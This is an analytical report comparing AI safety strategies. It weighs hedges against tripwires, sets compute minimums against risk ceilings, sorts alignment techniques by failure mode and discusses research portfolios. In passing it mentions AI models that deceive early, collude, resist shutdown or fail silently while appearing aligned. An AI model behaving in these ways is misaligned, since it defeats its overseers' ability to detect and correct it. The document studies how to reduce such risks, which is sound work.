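Changing one input at a time is unrealistic because some inputs depend on others, as adoption does on cost. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tests the effect of adding text about AI behaviour to a model's training data, counts the difficulty of implementing a technique as part of that cost. If adoption falls in a straight line between the two designs above, from 0.9 at 3.4 points to 0.3 at 10 points, then halving the hedge's cost raises its adoption to about 0.75 and its total from 27 to 68 per cent. If so, reducing a hedge's cost could be almost as valuable as a law that requires it.

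The chance that developers carry out a promised response also depends on its cost, as Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause suggests. Suppose the response costs 60 points instead of 20, and developers therefore carry it out 20 per cent of the time instead of 60. The expected cost of the tripwire design is still 3.4 points, because developers usually break the promise and avoid the higher cost. The risk removed falls by two-thirds, but someone judging the design only by what it had cost developers so far would not notice the change.

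Silent failure distorts the comparison in a similar way. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a framework in which developers correct the failures they detect, and each correction uses up some "capability headroom", the part of a model's capability budget that earlier corrections have not consumed. Undetected failures use up none, but they open a gap between how aligned the model appears and how aligned it is. In the example above, if d falls to 0.1, there are fewer true alarms and the tripwire design's capability cost drops from 3.4 to 2.4 points, so the design looks more competitive even though it now provides little protection.

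The model also treats every developer as equally dangerous, because it multiplies by the adoption share. If the careless tenth cause most of the risk, 90 per cent adoption achieves much less than it seems to. The model leaves out rivals' responses, which are the subject of the race models, and any assumptions the hedge itself depends on. It adds up lost performance, money and time as if they were interchangeable, although a developer may be able to bear one and not another. The source of the sacrifice also matters. Across the variations on the main scenario in Gan's work on allocating computing power, moving a given share of that power into safety research reduces the danger by 22 to 28 per cent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from serving customers.

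### A direct comparison of pacing rules

The most direct comparison published in 2026 covers rules for slowing AI development rather than designs for a single model, but the rules differ in much the same way. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, discusses two especially relevant ones. Under compute minimums, a company must use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. Like a hedge, this rule imposes the same burden however dangerous the company's models turn out to be. Under a risk threshold, outside assessors estimate the danger each company creates, and the company must keep it below, say, a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Like a tripwire, the threshold restricts a company only when the measured danger is high.

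The AI Futures Project prefers the threshold if governments can run it well. Compute minimums gain most of their extra time early, while models are still fairly weak, whereas the group thinks delay is most valuable near the end. A threshold also gives companies a reason to adopt safer designs they would otherwise reject as too expensive, even an algorithm a tenth as efficient. But it depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them for favourable estimates, and a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. Compute minimums are easier to verify, because an auditor can check how computing power was allocated. In the model, a threshold could have a higher d and u than any existing tripwire, or much lower ones.

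*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares six such rules mathematically. Its main scenario takes its figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements. In it, without any rule, AI systems go from automating all software engineering to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A regulator wants to guarantee that the combined monthly chance of catastrophe from three companies stays at or below about 5 per cent. It also wants to guarantee that no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake.

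Nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces risk. Fixed shares of computing power determine when each capability arrives but leave the risk uncertain, whereas a ceiling limits the risk but makes the delay uncertain. If safety research is as productive as the main scenario assumes, staying below the ceiling requires the full 12-month delay. The delay grows to 25 months if the research is half as productive, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A regulator who had promised the ceiling would then have to impose the kind of open-ended delay that developers have so far declined to accept.

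Gan also tested the rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. The compute minimums lowered the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. A 12-month pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety research lowered it by 21 to 68 points. The ceiling's effect varied most, from a fall of 74 points to a rise of 24, because it delays development late, when each extra month is spent alongside a dangerous model. The compute minimums impose a constant burden, but they also prolong the time spent with each model, so they would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 points if safety research achieved nothing.

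If safety research is productive enough, a company can keep both promises by learning first and developing later. It stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research for some months, then follows its original development schedule, with every stage delayed by the length of the pause. In the scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so after a one-year pause the company can repeat the original schedule with 12.5 per cent of its computing power instead of 50. Two versions of this policy show that greater efficiency does not always mean greater total safety.

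| | Thorough version | Inexpensive version |
|---|---|---|
| Months spent only on safety research | 12 | 7.5 |
| Value of services lost over five years | 13% | 4.1% |
| Value of services lost over two years | all | about half |
| Remaining chance of catastrophe | 2% | 8% |
| Percentage points of risk removed per 1% of five-year services | 5.6 | 16.3 |
| Lowest productivity at which it keeps the ceiling | 0.69 | 1 |

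The last row measures productivity relative to the main scenario, and the remaining risks assume a productivity of 1. The less thorough version removes nearly three times as much risk per unit of services lost. The thorough version removes a further 6 points of risk but gives up about another 9 per cent of services. Many people would gladly accept that worse rate to reduce the chance of catastrophe from 8 per cent to 2. The extra sacrifice also hedges against safety research being less productive than assumed. The less thorough version fails to meet its guarantee if there is any shortfall in productivity, while the thorough one can tolerate a shortfall of about 30 per cent. No rule can meet both guarantees below a productivity of 0.57, and Gan leaves open whether any rule can between 0.57 and 0.69.

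These results favour rules that respond to danger, and do so more strongly than the evidence on tripwires justifies, because Gan assumes that assessors can measure the monthly danger and that companies follow the rules. This makes d and u both effectively 1. The size of every effect rests on judgements rather than data, but the logic of the trade-off does not depend on those judgements. It implies that better measurements of how much safety research achieves would let companies keep the promises with less loss of competitiveness.

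### Which failures each method covers

The model's r also depends on what a technique protects against. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai rated seven alignment techniques on seven failure modes, conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. One is a safety tax too high for developers to accept. Three others are failures of assumptions discussed throughout this report: capabilities grow too far or too suddenly, models deceive early, and checking work is not much easier than doing it. The remaining three are collusion between AI systems; emergent misalignment, where training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly; and dangerous generalisation, where a model behaves well in training and badly elsewhere.

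| Technique | High safety tax? | Other failure modes, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | No | 5 (all but collusion) |
| Training on an AI system's ratings | No | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation (a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model) | No | 6 |
| Debate (two AI systems argue before a human judge) | Unclear | 5 (all but early deception) |
| Representation engineering (finding and altering a model's internal representation of, say, honesty) | No | 2 (early deception, dangerous generalisation) |
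| Iterated amplification | Yes | 1 (dangerous generalisation) |
| Scientist AI | Yes | 0, with 2 unclear (capability growth, collusion) |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current practice share almost all their failure modes, so a developer who uses all three is still exposed to the same five failure modes as one who uses human ratings alone. The two techniques with the fewest failure modes are the ones with a high tax. Dung and Mai think Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than standard models for the foreseeable future. Iterated amplification needs people to break tasks into parts, which is expensive and limits how capable the system can become.

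The table seems to confirm that more robust techniques have a higher capability cost, but the confirmation is shaky because the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, the AI systems that work on separate parts of a task in iterated amplification may deceive people or collude, but the table rules out both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has three failure modes besides its capability cost, while representation engineering, which has a low capability cost, has only two. The text also counts capability growth as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table leaves this undetermined.

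Representation engineering may be an exception to the trade-off between safety and capability. It is a low-cost addition to a trained model, and Dung and Mai know of no evidence that it significantly reduces performance. But one of its two weaknesses is early deception, the failure that people who favour hedged designs fear most. Counting failure modes gives each the same weight, so a developer who thinks deception is the main danger should care much more about whether a technique is vulnerable to it than about the technique's total number of weaknesses.

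The ratings are most useful for choosing combinations of methods. The only weakness that debate and representation engineering share is dangerous generalisation, so together they might cover nearly everything else, if developers can make them work in the same system. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model. Combining methods also adds their capability losses together, even when the second method makes up for the first one's failure to detect deception.

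Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory". The ratings are their own judgements, based on arguments and published experiments. They rate whether a technique might fail under a given condition but not how often, so the table doesn't provide a value of r.

### A robust method in reserve

A developer can use an efficient method now and keep a robust one ready. In Dung and Mai's example, it is unclear whether current training will produce models that resist being shut down. If it does, developers would benefit from having another training method ready, such as the one proposed for POST agents, which aims to produce agents that don't resist.

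Suppose that keeping such a method ready adds 1 point to the capability cost in the model. Because developers have prepared it, they carry out the switch 90 per cent of the time instead of 60, at a capability cost of 10 points instead of 20. The method removes 90 per cent of the risk when used. The design then removes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 40 per cent, of the risk, at a capability cost of 3.8 points. That is 0.107 per point, better than either original design. With 90 per cent adoption, the total reduction in risk is 36 per cent instead of 27. But a reserve method does not help developers notice failures, so if most failures are silent and d is 0.1, the total reduction falls to 7 per cent.

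The methods with the fewest failure modes may also be the hardest to keep in reserve. A developer can add representation engineering to a finished model, but switching to iterated amplification or Scientist AI could mean building a new system from scratch. Iterated amplification assumes that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI has its own architecture and training. Dung and Mai think Scientist AI might fit into the standard process, but say that researchers would need substantial experiments to find out. Until those are done, a developer who plans to fall back on Scientist AI would have to wait years for it.

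The AI Futures Project recommends testing its pacing rules on a small scale now, so that they are ready to use at short notice. It suggests starting with a requirement to spend 5 to 20 per cent of computing power on safety research, partly because nobody has worked out the details of what companies should publish. The group is also wary of plans to wait for an agreed milestone, because a government may change its mind, or people may agree that AI has reached the milestone only after it has passed more dangerous ones. In the model, the first problem lowers u and the second lowers d. Practice can help with both, since people who have run a procedure before know what the milestone looks like and have fewer excuses for not acting on it.

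### Hedging only where a tripwire cannot help

Another mixture uses tripwires for most failures and keeps hedges for those that are silent or irreversible. An invented example shows why irreversible failures merit different treatment. Suppose a developer is considering whether to let a model change customers' systems without approval. Doing so would be worth 10 points over the next three months, after which the developer will know whether it is safe. There is a 20 per cent chance that it isn't. If the developer could then withdraw the permission and repair the damage for 20 points, the expected loss is 4 points, which is less than the 10-point gain, so going ahead makes sense. If the damage would be permanent and amount to 100 points, the expected loss is 20 points, so it is better to wait.

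*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) develops this idea for a regulator facing a company that may know more and may care less about harm to others. Both learn about the technology as the company scales it up and as time passes, and the scaling is irreversible. The rule with the best worst-case guarantee caps how far the company may scale up in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Limiting scaling now preserves the option of stopping later at a level that is still safe.

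This cap lies between the two schools. It restrains the company before any alarm, as a hedge does, but loosens when the evidence is good, which a strict worst-case rule would not allow. It also has an advantage over AI companies' promises. Among rules with the same guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never later have reason to replace, at least if the technology has a finite number of levels. A promise of that kind should have a high u. The result applies less to silent failures, because the regulator gains from waiting only if time or experience eventually reveals the danger.

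Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a spectrum from optimistic scenarios, in which existing techniques are largely sufficient, to pessimistic ones, in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. The company warns that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs may be "sudden and hard to spot". It concludes that developers should act as if they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they aren't. Taken literally, that advice would justify hedging against every assumption that might fail.

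Adding a narrower hedge to the tripwire could reduce total risk more than either pure design. Suppose half the risk comes from failures that a tripwire usually catches (d = 0.8) and half from failures that it usually misses (d = 0.2), so the average is still the 0.5 used before. The developer keeps the tripwire and adds a hedge that removes 90 per cent of the second half. Together they remove 24 + 45 = 69 per cent of the risk. If the extra hedge has a capability cost of 4 points, the whole design costs 7.4 points and, on the straight line between cost and adoption used earlier, 54 per cent of developers adopt it. The total reduction in risk is then 37 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for either pure design. The combined design keeps its advantage as long as the extra hedge costs less than about 5.6 points.

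Real hedges may not divide neatly into those for visible failures and those for silent ones. Confining a model to low-risk systems protects against both, and a developer who does it only to prevent silent failures still gives up just as much capability. Measures aimed at particular actions, such as requiring a person to approve any irreversible action, are more promising. They don't restrict the model's other actions, and the developer doesn't have to guess which failures will be silent.

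### Research portfolios

Researchers can cover more assumptions than any one product can, because two teams may work on designs that no developer could combine, and nobody gives up capability until someone deploys the result. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, therefore argued that different teams should work under different assumptions, for example about how closely future AI systems will resemble present ones. By this standard, a line of research is worth pursuing if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions, even if most people doubt the ones it relies on. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose theoretical work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

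Anthropic also describes its research as a portfolio, but puts most of its effort into intermediate scenarios, where catastrophe is possible and hard work could prevent it. It expects safety research to matter most there. The work is less needed if safety turns out to be easy, and if safety turns out to be impossible, the company sees its role as collecting evidence of that and warning the world. Krakovna would look for neglected assumptions, whereas Anthropic looks for scenarios in which its own work can change the outcome. The two approaches can conflict over a project that addresses a neglected scenario but has little chance of success.

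The forum post *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* applies the same reasoning to companies' plans. It lists eight conditions on which Google DeepMind's 2025 plan depends, among them that tests can bring out a model's dangerous abilities and that Google will spend enough of its computing power on alignment. If the conditions were independent and each 90 per cent likely, there would be a 43 per cent chance that all eight hold. The post recommends plans with several parts that each depend on a different condition. If there were three such parts, and their conditions were independent and each 50 per cent likely, there would be an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one part works.

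Independence matters as much here as it does for audits. One commenter pointed out that every plan would fail together if a model could become vastly superhuman during 16 hours of training without any warning signs, though the commenter thought this scenario contradicted what researchers know about how models improve. Another praised a way to broaden the mix of plans that takes few resources: writing many stories and essays about AI systems that behave well and including them in training data. This probably has a small effect, but it doesn't interfere with any other plan. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that such training improves alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

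A research portfolio can still fail if developers don't adopt the designs it produces. Research on a robust design protects people only if the assumption the design guards against fails, the research succeeds and developers adopt the design. If the chances of these are 20, 25 and 30 per cent respectively, the research protects people 1.5 per cent of the time. Raising the chance of adoption to 90 per cent would help as much as tripling the chance that the research succeeds. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects should pursue the designs with a high tax. That would pay for the research, but private developers would still have to be willing to use the resulting designs, or the government would have to run the systems itself.
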